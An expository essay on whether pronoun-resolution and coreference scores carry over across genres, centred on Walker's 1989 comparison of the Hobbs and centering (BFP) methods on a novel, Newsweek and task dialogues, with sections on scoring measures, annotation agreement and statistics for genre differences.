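# Does performance on one kind of text predict performance on others? Testing language-understanding systems across genres, and the case for annotated reference corpora

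## What a claim of generality says, and the terms needed to test it

Computational linguists build systems that interpret text and talk, and test them on collections of real language. One long-standing test is pronoun resolution, in which a system must find the person or thing a pronoun refers to. It is part of coreference resolution, which means finding all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person, thing or event. Any score on such a test comes from a particular kind of language, very often news, but the people who build or adopt the system usually want to know how it will handle other kinds, such as a novel, a phone call or a set of repair instructions. A claim of generality is a claim that the system will do well on those too.

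Walker's *Evaluating Discourse Processing Algorithms* (1989) compares two pronoun-resolution methods on a novel, a news magazine and task-oriented dialogues, which are conversations between people doing a practical job. Two of its examples show why a claim of generality can fail. In the novel, Arthur Hailey's *Wheels*, an executive vice-president of Ford is getting ready to leave for the airport, and the next sentence begins "He had already breakfasted, alone." A program can find the pronoun's antecedent, the earlier expression it refers back to, by looking back one sentence, where there is only one man. In one of the dialogues, an expert guiding a client through the assembly of a plastic water pump tells the client to put "it" in a pan of water, and then says, "Stand it up." The client has the pump at hand and knows what to do, but a program that has only the words finds a pan of water just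 before the pronoun, and no pump.

Walker's experts typed their instructions, but the same thing happens whenever people talk about what they can both see. Linguists call a pronoun exophoric when it refers to something outside the text. *What You See is What You Get* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies such pronouns in 5,000 dialogues about pictures, in which workers marked what each of 29,722 pronouns referred to. Of the pronouns that stood for some nameable thing, 13% had no antecedent in the conversation. The best text-only system tested scored 74 out of 100 when the dialogue contained the antecedent and 66 when it did not, and an older statistical system fell from 40 to 2. Human annotators, who could see the picture, scored 88 with an antecedent and 90 without one.

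Spoken instruction is full of pronouns of this kind. In *MM-Conv*, Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues (2026) recorded 6.7 hours of people in virtual-reality headsets describing furnished apartments to a partner, and 49% of the speakers' references to objects were pronouns. They then showed strangers a single frame and the sentence that went with it. The strangers clicked on the right object for 73% of full descriptions ("the black sofa in the corner") but only 37% of pronouns, or 55% if they could also read the preceding talk. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that handles both images and text, identified the right object for 53% of full descriptions and 30% of pronouns with the preceding talk supplied. The strangers could not see the moving scene, so their scores measure how much a transcript and one picture leave out, not whether the original partner was confused.

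Supplying the missing objects as data does not necessarily close the gap either. In an experiment in *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems* (2026), language models received descriptions of every object in the scene along with the dialogue. When the experimenters deleted earlier mentions of objects from the dialogue, one model lost about 11 points and another about 5, even with worked examples in the prompt, because the models were relying on what people had already said.

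### Genre, register, topic and domain

A genre is a kind of text or talk that people recognise by its purpose and setting, such as news, fiction, a vlog or a how-to guide. Topic is the subject matter, and texts in different genres can share one, so a news report, a vlog and a how-to guide can all be about bicycles. A register is the pattern of language features that goes with a situation of use. Register can shift within a text, while genre applies to the text as a whole. The first chapter of *Wheels* is fiction, yet Walker found it close to conversation because much of it is reported talk in short sentences.

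"Domain" is the loosest of the four words. As Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, researchers use it for almost any property of a text, apart from its language, that makes a system do worse when it is moved to different text. In-domain testing uses the kind of data a system was built or trained on, and out-of-domain testing uses another kind. These labels don't specify whether the genre, the topic or something else changed.

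Register is the one that linguists have learned to measure. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features, among them past-tense verbs and various pronouns, in texts from 23 registers, and looked for features that rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in fiction and scarce in legal contracts, as Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) explain in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. Biber therefore treated them as signs of one dimension, narrative versus non-narrative, and found six dimensions in all. Another runs from references that depend on the situation to references that the text spells out, which is close to the difference between the pump and the vice-president.

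The word "it" occurs 19,063 times per million words in television and film and 4,811 times per million in academic writing, according to the University of Arizona's *CAA pronouns by register* (2022). Screenwriters wrote that dialogue, so it is only a stand-in for real conversation. If every "it" needs resolving and a system resolves nine out of ten correctly in both genres, a user will encounter about 1,900 mistakes in a million words of screen dialogue and about 480 in a million words of academic prose, even though the system's accuracy is the same.

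Biber later used such counts to argue against describing "English in general". Of 133 four-word sequences that are common in conversation, such as "I was going to", only four are also common in academic prose. From many comparisons like this one, Biber (2012) concluded in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* that the average pattern of a mixed corpus does not accurately describe any register. Averaged test scores have the same problem. A system that scores 85 on news and 55 on dialogue averages 70 on an even mixture of the two, which is not its score on either.

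### Corpora, agreement and scores

A corpus is a collection of real texts or transcripts assembled for study or testing. To test a system on a corpus, people first mark the correct analyses in it, following written rules called the annotation scheme. A marked corpus that others can also use is called an annotated reference corpus.

The marks are only as good as the people's consistency, so researchers have several annotators do the same text independently and report inter-annotator agreement. Raw agreement flatters, because annotators will sometimes coincide by luck. The usual correction is kappa:

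κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people choose between two equally common labels and agree 80% of the time, chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Barrett and colleagues had groups of three annotators sort passages from eleven genres, and kappa was 0.53 when the annotators saw one sentence and 0.66 when they saw five. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label. Every annotator labelled the line "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it comes from a work of fiction.

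The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right. It suits a fixed list of cases with one answer each. When a system can also give no answer or extra answers, researchers use two figures. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system found. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. The statistical system in Yu and colleagues' test had a precision of 79 and a recall of 27 on pronouns with an antecedent in the dialogue. It was usually right when it answered, but it seldom answered, so its F1 was 40.

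Full coreference resolution is harder to score because the output is a set of groups. In the invented instructions "Pick up the pump. Stand it up. Grip the handle and twist it. Does it work?", the correct grouping puts the pump with the first and third "it", and the handle with the second. One system might wrongly put the third "it" with the handle, and another might put all five expressions in one group. Three measures are in common use. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), MUC counts links, B-cubed counts mentions (the individual expressions) and CEAF counts entities. CoNLL F1, the main score usually reported, is the average of the three F1 scores.

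| Measure | One "it" misplaced | Everything in one group |
|---|---|---|
| MUC (links) | 66.7 | 85.7 |
| B-cubed (mentions) | 73.3 | 68.4 |
| CEAF (entities) | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| CoNLL F1 | 73.3 | 68.0 |

MUC counts *n* − 1 links for a group of *n* expressions, so the correct answer has three. The system with one mistake also has three links, two of them correct, so its precision and recall are both two thirds. The lazy system has four links, including all three correct ones, so its recall is perfect and its precision is three quarters. B-cubed scores each expression separately and averages the results over all five. The misplaced "it" is in a group of three whose other two members refer to a different entity, so its precision is one third. CEAF pairs each correct group with at most one of the system's groups and scores the overlap, so the lazy system scores badly because it has only one group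 for two entities.

MUC ranks the lazy system first, which is a known weakness. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes MUC's bias toward over-merged output and the low agreement among the three measures, but still uses their average because that is standard in the field. None of the three measures accounts for what the expressions mean, so a misplaced "it" lowers the score as much as a misplaced name in the same position. A score of 73 on the pump dialogues is therefore a different achievement from a 73 on a text full of repeated names.

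### Level, ranking and explanation

"It generalises" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A claim of **level** is that the score carries over, so a system that scores 80 on news will score about 80 on task dialogue. Someone deploying the system needs this claim to hold. A claim of **ranking** is that the order of systems carries over, so the system that is better on news is also better on dialogue. This is enough for someone choosing between systems. A claim of **explanation** is that the mechanism or theory behind the results holds in the new genre. Theorists care most about this claim, which is the hardest to infer from a score.

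Systems can keep their ranking across genres without keeping their scores, and vice versa. If system A scores 85 on news and 60 on dialogue while system B scores 75 and 50, both scores fall by 25 points but A still ranks first. If A instead goes from 80 to 78 while B goes from 78 to 80, the scores barely change but the ranking reverses.

A system's score can carry over to a new genre even when the explanation for that score does not. Suppose A uses the theory that a pronoun refers to whatever the conversation is currently about, and it resolves 80 of 100 pronouns in news. In a dialogue about a pump, 80 of the 100 pronouns refer to the pump, and A answers "the pump" every time. It scores 80 again, but it misses all 20 pronouns for which the talk had moved to another part, and a program with no theory that always guessed "the pump" would have done as well. The explanation can also hold while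 the score falls. If 25 of the 100 pronouns refer to things nobody has mentioned, and A still resolves 80% of the other 75, its score drops to 60, though its theory works as well as before wherever the text mentions what the pronoun refers to.

Rankings can change in real results too, even within a single corpus. In Yu and colleagues' test, adding raw image features to the best text-only system raised its score by about two points on pronouns with an antecedent in the dialogue and lowered it by about two points on the rest. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared the writing of seven open language models with human writing on Biber's 67 features. Which model came closest to the human texts depended on the register, and larger models were not reliably closer than smaller ones.

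On explanation, Walker gives an example from a dialogue about a pump. After "Stand it up", the expert tells the client to pump the little handle with the red cap on "it", and then asks "Does it work?" One of the two methods treats the pump as the centre of attention throughout. It therefore wrongly takes the red cap's "it" to be the pump rather than the handle, and because of that mistake it correctly takes the final "it" to be the pump. Walker calls a right answer reached for the wrong reason a false positive, and concedes that judging which answers are false positives is partly subjective.

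Biber gives a cleaner example from grammar. English speakers can drop "that" in "I thought (that) I would go", and one proposed explanation is that they drop it more readily when both clauses have the same subject. This fits newspapers very well, where writers omit "that" over 70% of the time when the subject is the same and about 15% of the time otherwise. In conversation, speakers omit it over 80% of the time either way. A linguist who had studied only newspapers would have found a real effect but would have been wrong to extend it to conversation.

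### The trouble with constructed examples

Early theories of discourse, meaning theories of how people interpret connected sentences in context, mostly made explanation claims. Researchers tended to support these claims with a few sentences written for the purpose. Walker's paper, for instance, illustrates a method with "Lyn's mom is a gardener. Craige likes her." A rule of grammar stops "her" from referring to Craige, and the method picks Lyn's mom. The example shows clearly how the method works, but not how often real pronouns look like this one or what share of them the method would get wrong, because whoever writes such an example also chooses which difficulties to leave out.

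Walker and Moore's *Empirical Studies in Discourse* (1997) complained chiefly that earlier models were built on a few constructed examples, which made it hard to tell whether they held beyond those examples. Using real data did not fully remove this worry. Cohen's *The Pragmatics of Referring and the Modality of Communication* (1984) had already warned that discourse algorithms may depend on the corpora they were developed from, many of which consisted of typed dialogue, and that speech might need something different.

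Walker and Moore's remedy has four steps. Researchers first identify features of the discourse, the task and the context that might matter. They build a causal model of how those features produce the behaviour, test it on the kind of data it was made for, and only then extend it to other discourses and tasks and test it again. An example they cite shows how modest a claim is when testing stops at the third step. Lappin and Leass tested a pronoun-resolution method on computer manuals, switching off its parts one at a time. Walker and Moore report their finding that, "for this type of text", favouring antecedents in a parallel grammatical position made no difference.

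## Two pronoun-resolution methods tried on a novel, a news magazine and task dialogues

Walker applied each of two published methods of pronoun resolution by hand to 281 pronouns from real texts and dialogues, following the written instructions as a computer would. The inventors of both methods expected a further component to reason about meaning and speakers' intentions. Walker left it out because she wanted to compare the methods across genres, and its success would have depended on the knowledge it had been given about cars, politics or pumps. The only information about meaning she let the methods use was selectional restrictions, which limit what can sensibly go with a verb (people can eat a sandwich but not a meeting). Her scores therefore show how well a program can resolve pronouns from grammar and the current topic, without broader knowledge of the world.

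For the written genres, she used the first 100 third-person pronouns in the opening chapter of *Wheels* and the first 100 in *Newsweek* of July 7, 1975. For task-oriented dialogue, she used five typed conversations about the water pump from Cohen's work. They contain 81 uses of "it" and no other pronouns except "I" and "you".

### Hobbs's search through the sentence

Jerry Hobbs's method, from 1976, uses little besides the grammar of the sentences. It needs a parse tree for each one, which is a diagram that divides the sentence into phrases inside phrases. The whole sentence is at the top, its subject is on a branch just below, and a noun inside a prepositional phrase is several branches further down. To find an antecedent, the program does the following:

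1. Start at the pronoun and climb the tree to the first noun phrase or clause above it.
2. Search the branches to the left of the climb, left to right and one level at a time. Propose any noun phrase that has another noun phrase or a clause between it and the point reached.
3. If the point reached is the top of the sentence, search the previous sentence from its top, again left to right and one level at a time, then the sentence before that, and so on.
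4. If it is not the top, climb to the next noun phrase or clause. If it is a noun phrase, propose it, unless the climb came up through its core (the phrase without "the" or "a"). Then propose any noun phrase to the left of the climb, without looking inside phrases, and go back to step 3.

The program accepts the first proposal that agrees with the pronoun in gender and number and makes sense with the verb. The condition in step 2 keeps "her" in "Craige likes her" from referring to Craige.

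In one of the pump dialogues, the expert tells the client to take a blue cap with two prongs, then to insert the rubber ring into "that blue cap", and then types "Now screw it onto the cylinder." The program climbs from "it" to the top of the sentence, finds no noun phrase on the left, and moves to the previous instruction. It finds the rubber ring first there because the ring is the direct object of "insert", one level higher than the cap, which is inside the phrase beginning with "into". A ring is something a person might screw onto a cylinder, so the program stops there, although the expert meant the cap.

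The procedure does better when the antecedent is in the pronoun's own sentence. When the expert mentions "the large blue cap with the hole in it", the procedure climbs from "it" past the hole to the phrase about the cap, which is the correct antecedent.

### The centre of attention

Brennan, Friedman and Pollard (1987), in *A Centering Approach to Pronouns*, started instead from what the talk is about. Their method, which Walker calls BFP after their initials, builds on centering, a theory by Barbara Grosz, Aravind Joshi and Scott Weinstein of how speakers keep a stretch of talk coherent. Friedman is an earlier form of Walker's own name, so she helped devise one of the two methods in her study.

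In centering, each utterance has a list of the things it mentions. BFP ranks them by grammatical role, with the subject first, then the object, then the other parts of the sentence. Each utterance also has one centre, the thing it is about. This is the highest-ranked item on the previous utterance's list that the new utterance mentions again. A speaker who uses a pronoun for anything on that list must also use one for the centre.

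The program lists every possible assignment of antecedents to the pronouns, removes those that break a rule of grammar or centering, and ranks the rest by how smoothly the discourse would flow. The rank depends on whether the centre has stayed the same and whether it comes first in the new utterance's list. The table numbers the four outcomes from most to least preferred, using the names that later writers use.

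| | Centre unchanged | Centre changed |
|---|---|---|
| Centre comes first in the new list | 1. Continue | 3. Smooth shift |
| Something else comes first | 2. Retain | 4. Rough shift |

Brennan and colleagues use their own names in their main example. Brennan drives an Alfa Romeo, she drives too fast, and Friedman races her on weekends. The last sentence is "She often beats her." Both drivers are women, so gender doesn't show which pronoun refers to whom. The program lists 16 combinations of centre and antecedents for this sentence, and the rules eliminate 14. The sentence is a smooth shift if Friedman beats Brennan and a rough shift if Brennan beats Friedman. The program prefers smooth shifts, so it chooses the reading in which Friedman wins.

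BFP correctly resolves the blue cap example, which Hobbs's method got wrong. The expert has been talking about the cap for several turns, so the cap is the centre of the instruction about the rubber ring. In the next instruction, "Now screw it onto the cylinder", reading "it" as the ring would move the centre from the cap to the ring (a smooth shift), while reading "it" as the cap would keep the centre on the cap (a continuation). BFP ranks continuations above smooth shifts, so it chooses the cap.

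A right answer of this kind doesn't make BFP a good account of how people read. In *Current Theories of Centering for Pronoun Interpretation*, Kehler (1997) invented a story in which Terry leaves Tony a message, Tony calls him back at six in the morning, and the next sentence begins "He was furious". Kehler and several informants at first took "he" to be Tony, whatever came after it. BFP takes "he" to be Terry if the sentence continues "for being woken up so early", but Tony if it continues "with him for being woken up so early". The program can't settle the centre until it has the whole sentence, so a later word can change its reading of the first one. Kehler's evidence is constructed sentences and a few people's intuitions, but it concerns how a reading develops during the sentence, which Walker's tally could not pick up because she scored only the final answer.

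### The counts

In her hand simulation, Walker applied strict rules and generally counted a failure where the published instructions did not cover a sentence. For example, BFP, which ranks by grammatical role, assumes that an utterance has only one subject, but *Wheels* has many lines with another subject inside a quotation, such as one that begins "She continued, unperturbed" and goes on to quote the woman's remark about a Mr. Vale. Walker also counted a failure when BFP ended with two equally good readings. Hobbs's method never ends that way because it makes one proposal at a time, and by her reckoning this rule favoured it in two cases.

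| Sample | Pronouns | Hobbs correct | BFP correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wheels* | 100 | 88 | 90 |
| *Newsweek* | 100 | 89 | 79 |
| Pump dialogues | 81 | 51 | 49 |

The dialogue figures are counts out of 81, or 63% for Hobbs and 60% for BFP. Both methods did significantly worse on the dialogues than on the written texts (χ² = 22.05 for Hobbs and 21.55 for BFP). Walker found no significant difference between the two methods, either on any one sample or on all three together (χ² = 3.25).

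The comparison between methods rests on very few pronouns. Walker also sorted the pronouns by which method got them right, and by that breakdown the two methods part company on only 31 of the 281, and on only four of the 81 in the dialogues. BFP's lead of two on the novel comes down to one sentence. Just after the executive has "breakfasted, alone", a housekeeper brings a tray to "his desk". Hobbs's method takes "his" to be the housekeeper's, because the housekeeper is the nearest candidate in the same sentence, and as a result it gets four pronouns in a row wrong. Without the housekeeper, it would have led on the novel by 92 to 90. (The tallies also disagree with one another by a pronoun here and there: the breakdown gives BFP 80 on *Newsweek*, not 79.)

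The breakdown also shows that the three samples do not contain the same pronouns. In this table "he" includes "him" and "his".

| Pronoun and sample | Number | Hobbs correct | BFP correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he" in *Wheels* | 75 | 67 | 73 |
| "he" in *Newsweek* | 63 | 61 | 55 |
| "it" in *Wheels* | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| "it" in *Newsweek* | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| "it" in the dialogues | 81 | 51 | 49 |

Each method resolved 128 of the 138 uses of "he", or 93%. On "it" in the two written texts, Hobbs got 24 of 33 (73%) and BFP got 18 of 33 (55%). When only "it" is counted, BFP did no worse on the dialogues than on the written texts, and Hobbs's drop from writing to dialogue shrinks from about 25 points to about 10. Thirty-three pronouns are too few to settle the matter, but much of the apparent difficulty with dialogue may be a difficulty with "it", which makes up all of the dialogue sample and only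 a sixth of the written one. Either method will get about six in ten right on repair conversations whatever the cause, but explaining that result requires separating the effect of dialogue from the effect of "it".

In *Pronoun Resolution in Unrestricted Text*, Fraurud (1988) applied one simple method by hand to three kinds of written Swedish, and the results support both points. The method picks the nearest earlier noun phrase that agrees with the pronoun, or the subject of that noun phrase's clause if the subject also agrees. It resolved 99% of singular pronouns in short stories, 93% in court reports and 75% in articles about technical inventions. Almost all the pronouns in the stories referred to people, while almost all those in the articles referred to things. This does not explain the whole difference, because among pronouns for things alone, the method resolved 31 of 34 in the court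 reports and 82 of 110 in the articles.

### Why the dialogues were hard

In Fraurud's Swedish texts, 97% of pronouns for things had their antecedent in the same sentence or the one before. In the pump dialogues, however, the expert often goes back to something that nobody has mentioned for a while. Of the 29 dialogue pronouns that both methods missed, 20 referred to the pump itself.

Walker, following Grosz, calls the pump the global focus, meaning the object that the whole task is about, whichever part is being discussed. In 15 of the 20 cases a cue word such as "now" signalled the return to it. The other five had no signal, and Walker supposes that the client understood them because the pump was in plain view. Neither method keeps track of the pump once the dialogue has moved on to a ring or a cap. BFP looks for its centre in the previous utterance. Hobbs's method can search back any distance,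 but it accepts the first candidate that fits, and the most recently mentioned part usually fits.

Some failures caused others. In one dialogue the client reports "Sorry no luck", and the expert answers "I bet it's the stupid red thing", meaning that the red thing is the cause of the trouble. Both methods get that "it" wrong because nobody has mentioned the trouble by name. The expert then says to take "it" out, and the client replies that "it" is stuck. Both of these pronouns refer to the red thing, and both methods get them wrong too, because their choices depend on the first one. Walker calls this error chaining. It accounts for 22 of Hobbs's 53 failures over the three samples and 19 of BFP's 63. She thought it misleading to report scores that leave out the chained errors, since a program in use would make all of them. But she wanted researchers to report the size of the effect, because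 one correction can greatly improve a method whose failures come in chains.

Four of the dialogue failures came from having two people in the conversation. In one, a speaker has a little red piece left over and doesn't know what to do with it. The other person mentions a hole in the green plunger, and the first replies, "I don't think it goes in there." A human reader easily sees that "it" is still the red piece, but both methods go to the latest utterance, where the most prominent thing is the hole. Walker suggests that something a speaker has asked about stays in focus until somebody answers the question. Neither method keeps track of unanswered questions in this way, and a single author's prose seldom requires it.

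### A repair that used the test data

Walker then changed BFP in three ways. She gave it the pump as a global focus to fall back on at the start of a new segment of the task. She let "it" refer to an event or a whole statement, as in a *Newsweek* passage where a plea by the CIA's director precedes "It was a forlorn hope." She also borrowed a rule from David Carter, under which the program prefers an antecedent in the same sentence only if the discourse has no established centre or if the centre cannot be right. BFP's count of correct answers rose from 90 to 93 on the novel, from 79 to 84 on *Newsweek* and from 49 to 64 on the dialogues. On the dialogues alone, BFP now did significantly better than Hobbs's method (χ² = 4.31), which she had not changed. Over all three samples the two methods still did not differ significantly, and each still did worse on the dialogues than on the written samples.

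Walker designed the repair after studying these failures and then scored it on the same 81 pronouns, so the new dialogue score is little evidence of how BFP would do on other dialogues. The gain of 15 equals the number of signalled references to the pump. Using "now" to send the listener back to the main object may be a habit of expert speakers in general, or only of the few people in these five conversations about one pump.

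Even within the sample, the repaired rules appear to have a problem. Under Walker's rules for dividing the dialogues, "now", "next" or "then" begins a new segment, and so does an instruction to pick something up. The expert's "Now screw it onto the cylinder" should therefore begin a segment. A program that followed the repaired rules to the letter would drop the blue cap there and turn to the pump, losing an answer it previously had right. Walker seems to have treated the cap passage as a single segment. That is sensible, but it relies on human judgment, and the full 15-point gain is possible only if no "now" misled the program.

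Other limits affect both the original and the repaired scores. Hobbs had used the novel and the *Newsweek* articles to develop his method, so its scores of 88 and 89 are in-domain, while its 51 out of 81 on the task dialogues is out-of-domain. Some of the drop may come from testing the method on text he had not used to develop it. BFP had no such advantage on the novel and the articles, since its inventors had illustrated it with short made-up passages, yet its overall score fell by about as much.

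The hand simulation also gave the methods help that no program of the time could count on. Walker assumed a correct parse tree for every sentence, and said she had no way to measure how much this helped Hobbs's method. She told both methods who was speaking in reported conversation, which four correct answers in the novel depended on, and let them use "they" to refer to people who had been mentioned separately. In the written texts, she started a new segment at each paragraph break unless the paragraph's first sentence had a pronoun as its subject or a pronoun with no possible antecedent before it in that sentence. These choices are reasonable, but someone else might make different ones, which would change the scores.

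Because both methods' performance varied so much across three kinds of language, Walker asked how they would do on kinds she had not tried. Her list of differences that might matter includes text versus interaction, one speaker in charge versus two on an equal footing, human versus computer partners, and speech versus typing. She called for an annotated corpus containing several such types, so that researchers could use the same data to test how general their theories were.

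### Larger tests, without the dialogues

The next comparisons were larger but did not cover a wider range of texts. Strube and Hahn (1999), in *Functional Centering*, again worked by hand, comparing BFP with their own revision of centering on 1,195 pronouns from English and German fiction and newspapers. Their method drops the ranking of transitions. It puts things the reader already knows ahead of new ones, orders each group by position in the text, and takes the first that fits as the pronoun's referent.

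| Test set | Pronouns | BFP correct | Functional centering correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemingway stories | 274 | 193 (70%) | 214 (78%) |
| *New York Times* | 302 | 245 (81%) | 252 (83%) |
| German fiction | 299 | 236 (79%) | 248 (83%) |
| *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* | 320 | 227 (71%) | 270 (84%) |

Functional centering did better than the other method on all four sets, which covered two genres and two languages. Strube and Hahn did not claim statistical significance, because they had not drawn the texts at random.

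One of their German examples shows where the gap comes from. A newspaper article says that a remark by Ruth Messinger in a television debate will not change Rudolph Giuliani's near-certain re-election as mayor of New York, and then that all the city's newspapers support him. The German word for the remark is masculine, so the same pronoun could mean "him" or "it". BFP keeps the remark as its centre, so it wrongly interprets the newspapers, and then the unions, as supporting the remark. Functional centering resolves the pronoun to Giuliani, whom the article had already introduced and who comes first in the preceding sentence. Over the whole test, error chains of this kind account for 94 of BFP's wrong pronouns and 55 of functional centering's.

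Strube and Hahn's BFP scores by genre are harder to reconcile with Walker's. In her test, BFP scored 90% on a Hailey novel and 79% on a news magazine. In theirs, it scored 70% on Hemingway and 81% on the *New York Times*, and their German results reverse the order again. Their procedure differed from hers because they split complex sentences into clauses. Even so, a single score for fiction would not reflect BFP's performance on either Hailey or Hemingway.

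Tetreault (2001), in *A Corpus-Based Evaluation of Centering and Pronoun Resolution*, replaced the hand simulation with programs. He ran several methods on 1,694 pronouns from 195 *New York Times* articles and 511 from three works of fiction, all with parse trees that people had already prepared. His S-list is a simplified form of a later method by Strube. Left-Right Centering, his own method, searches the current sentence before earlier ones. Its revised version gives a low rank to anything before the subject, such as "the city" in "In the city, Smith said".

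| Method | *New York Times* (% correct) | Fiction (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BFP | 59.4 | 46.4 |
| S-list | 71.7 | 66.1 |
| Left-Right Centering | 74.9 | 72.1 |
| Hobbs | 76.8 | 80.1 |
| Left-Right Centering, revised | 80.4 | 81.1 |

The five methods rank in the same order in both genres, which is good evidence that rankings carry over between news and fiction. The order differs from Walker's, though. She found Hobbs and BFP about level overall, with BFP slightly ahead on the novel, whereas here Hobbs leads BFP by 17 points on news and 34 on fiction. A rule that always picks the most recent matching noun phrase got about 60% in each genre, and BFP did no better than this on news and much worse on fiction. S-list beat a version of Left-Right Centering with randomly ordered candidates on news (71.7 to 69.4) but lost to it on fiction (66.1 to 71.1).

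Much of BFP's fall comes from choices that an implementer must make before running the method. Its inventors did not say how to find an antecedent within the pronoun's own sentence, which is where over 71% of pronouns in the *New York Times* sample had theirs. Tetreault had BFP search the previous sentences first and the current one only if that failed, an order he says may not be the best for it. He also ignored segments, though he expected that using them would have helped every method. He scored more leniently than Walker, counting a pronoun as correct if the program linked it to any mention of the right person or thing, even a pronoun that the program had itself got wrong, so one wrong link did not make later links count as wrong.

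In both studies the evaluators' own method won, and Tetreault had picked his revision after trying eight variants on the newspaper articles. Walker's repair has the same weakness, but it is milder here because the revision's gain rose from five and a half points on news to nine on fiction. Tetreault concluded that methods using grammar alone probably can't score above the mid-80s, and that reaching 90% across several domains would take knowledge of meaning.

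Neither study included conversation. Tetreault removed every pronoun inside quotation marks because S-list and BFP cannot handle quoted text. The larger samples therefore give better evidence about how the methods rank on written prose, but none about conversation, where both of Walker's methods had done badly.

### What a score leaves out

Tetreault's summary of Walker's results reports her dialogue counts, out of 81, as percentages. He gives 51% for Hobbs, 49% for BFP and 64% for BFP after the repair, but the right figures are 63%, 60% and 79%. The mistake makes the drop from print to dialogue look about 12 points larger than it was. He also credits the whole improvement to Carter's rule, although the 15 extra dialogue pronouns that BFP got right after the repair match the references to the pump.

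Byron (2001), in *The Uncommon Denominator*, proposed a standard form of report that would make such slips less likely. Researchers would name the corpus, its genre and its size, list every pronoun type they covered, give the number of pronouns they left out for each reason, and report the results for each pronoun separately. Byron's example is Hobbs's own evaluation of his method, which resolved 93% of the uses of "he" but only 77% of the uses of "it". The method will therefore score higher on a text that mentions many people than on one about pump parts.

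Byron also proposed a new score, the resolution rate:

resolution rate = correct answers / (pronouns tested + referring pronouns left out)

The resolution rate counts every pronoun that refers to something, because researchers usually leave out pronouns that their method was not built to handle. Somebody had asked Byron why anyone still worked on pronouns when one technique got 93% of them right, but that figure covered only singular personal pronouns whose antecedent was a noun phrase. To show the format, Byron invents a study of problem-solving dialogues containing 485 pronouns that refer to something. The researchers exclude 198 of them, including plurals, "this" and "that", and references to events. Their technique gets 248 of the remaining 287 right, which is 86%, but its resolution rate is 51%, or 248 of all 485.

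Byron recommends calculating the resolution rate on a variety of corpora. The rate is useful for testing generality because the exclusions differ from genre to genre. A technique that skips references to events misses few pronouns in a biography but many in a conversation about a repair. The rate for Tetreault's comparison can't be calculated from the published figures, because he gives the number of pronouns outside quotation marks but not the number inside them. In fiction, the pronouns inside quotation marks are the closest to conversation.

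## How to measure variation between genres

Walker's counts give each method three scores, one for each kind of language. Anyone who wants a single figure has to choose how to combine them, and for Hobbs's method that choice can change the figure by 18 points.

| Summary | Hobbs | BFP | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (all correct answers ÷ all pronouns) | 228/281 = 81.1% | 218/281 = 77.6% | How often was the method right on the pronouns Walker collected? |
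| Average of the three genre scores | 80.0% | 76.5% | How well does it do if every genre matters equally? |
| Worst genre | 63.0% | 60.5% | How badly does it do where it does worst? |

The pooled score depends on the number of pronouns in each sample. If Walker had found 1,000 dialogue pronouns instead of 81, and Hobbs's method had resolved them at the same rate, its pooled score would be 67%, although the method would be no worse. The average over genres avoids this problem, but equal weights suit few users. A company that gets nine in ten of its pronouns from repair conversations should expect about 66%. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) weights question types equally on a benchmark, where each type has its own reported score, and by share of traffic when monitoring a model in use, where an error matters in proportion to the traffic it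 affects.

The worst-genre score suits a user who needs a method to work in every genre, but the lowest of several noisy scores is partly low by chance. If a method's true accuracy were 80% in each of ten genres and someone tested it on 50 pronouns from each, the lowest of the ten scores would average about 71%.

### Testing whether the genres differ

The chi-square test measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if Hobbs's method were equally accurate in all three genres, at its pooled rate of 81.1%. Each count adds (observed − expected)² / expected to the statistic.

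| Sample | Correct: observed (expected) | Wrong: observed (expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wheels* | 88 (81.14) | 12 (18.86) | 3.08 |
| *Newsweek* | 89 (81.14) | 11 (18.86) | 4.04 |
| Pump dialogues | 51 (65.72) | 30 (15.28) | 17.48 |
| Total | | | 24.60 |

The 30 wrong answers in the dialogues contribute (30 − 15.28)² / 15.28 = 14.2 to the total. With three samples, chance gives a total above 5.99 one time in twenty, and above 24.6 about five times in a million. The same calculation for BFP gives 22.6. Walker printed 22.05 and 21.55, slightly less than her table gives, but the conclusion is the same.

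A large chi-square is strong evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't measure its size, because the statistic also grows with the number of pronouns. The scores show the size. Hobbs's method got 88.5% on the written texts and 63.0% on the dialogues, a gap of 25.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 37. Both calculations wrongly assume that the 281 pronouns are independent.

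### Eighty-one pronouns from five dialogues

The later errors in one of Walker's error chains add little new information about the method, and the same goes for 20 misses that all refer to one pump. Statisticians who survey households met the same problem, since people in one household tend to answer alike. Their correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies to several texts by one author, is the design effect:

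design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster (in Walker's data, pronouns per dialogue). The intraclass correlation *r* is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if the dialogues are all equally hard and 1 if a method gets every case right in some dialogues and every case wrong in the others. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

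Five dialogues with 81 pronouns average 16.2 pronouns each. If *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 15.2 × 0.1 = 2.52, so the 81 pronouns give about as much information as 32 independent ones. The 95% interval around Hobbs's 63% then widens from ±10.5 points to ±16.7, and runs from about 46% to 80%.

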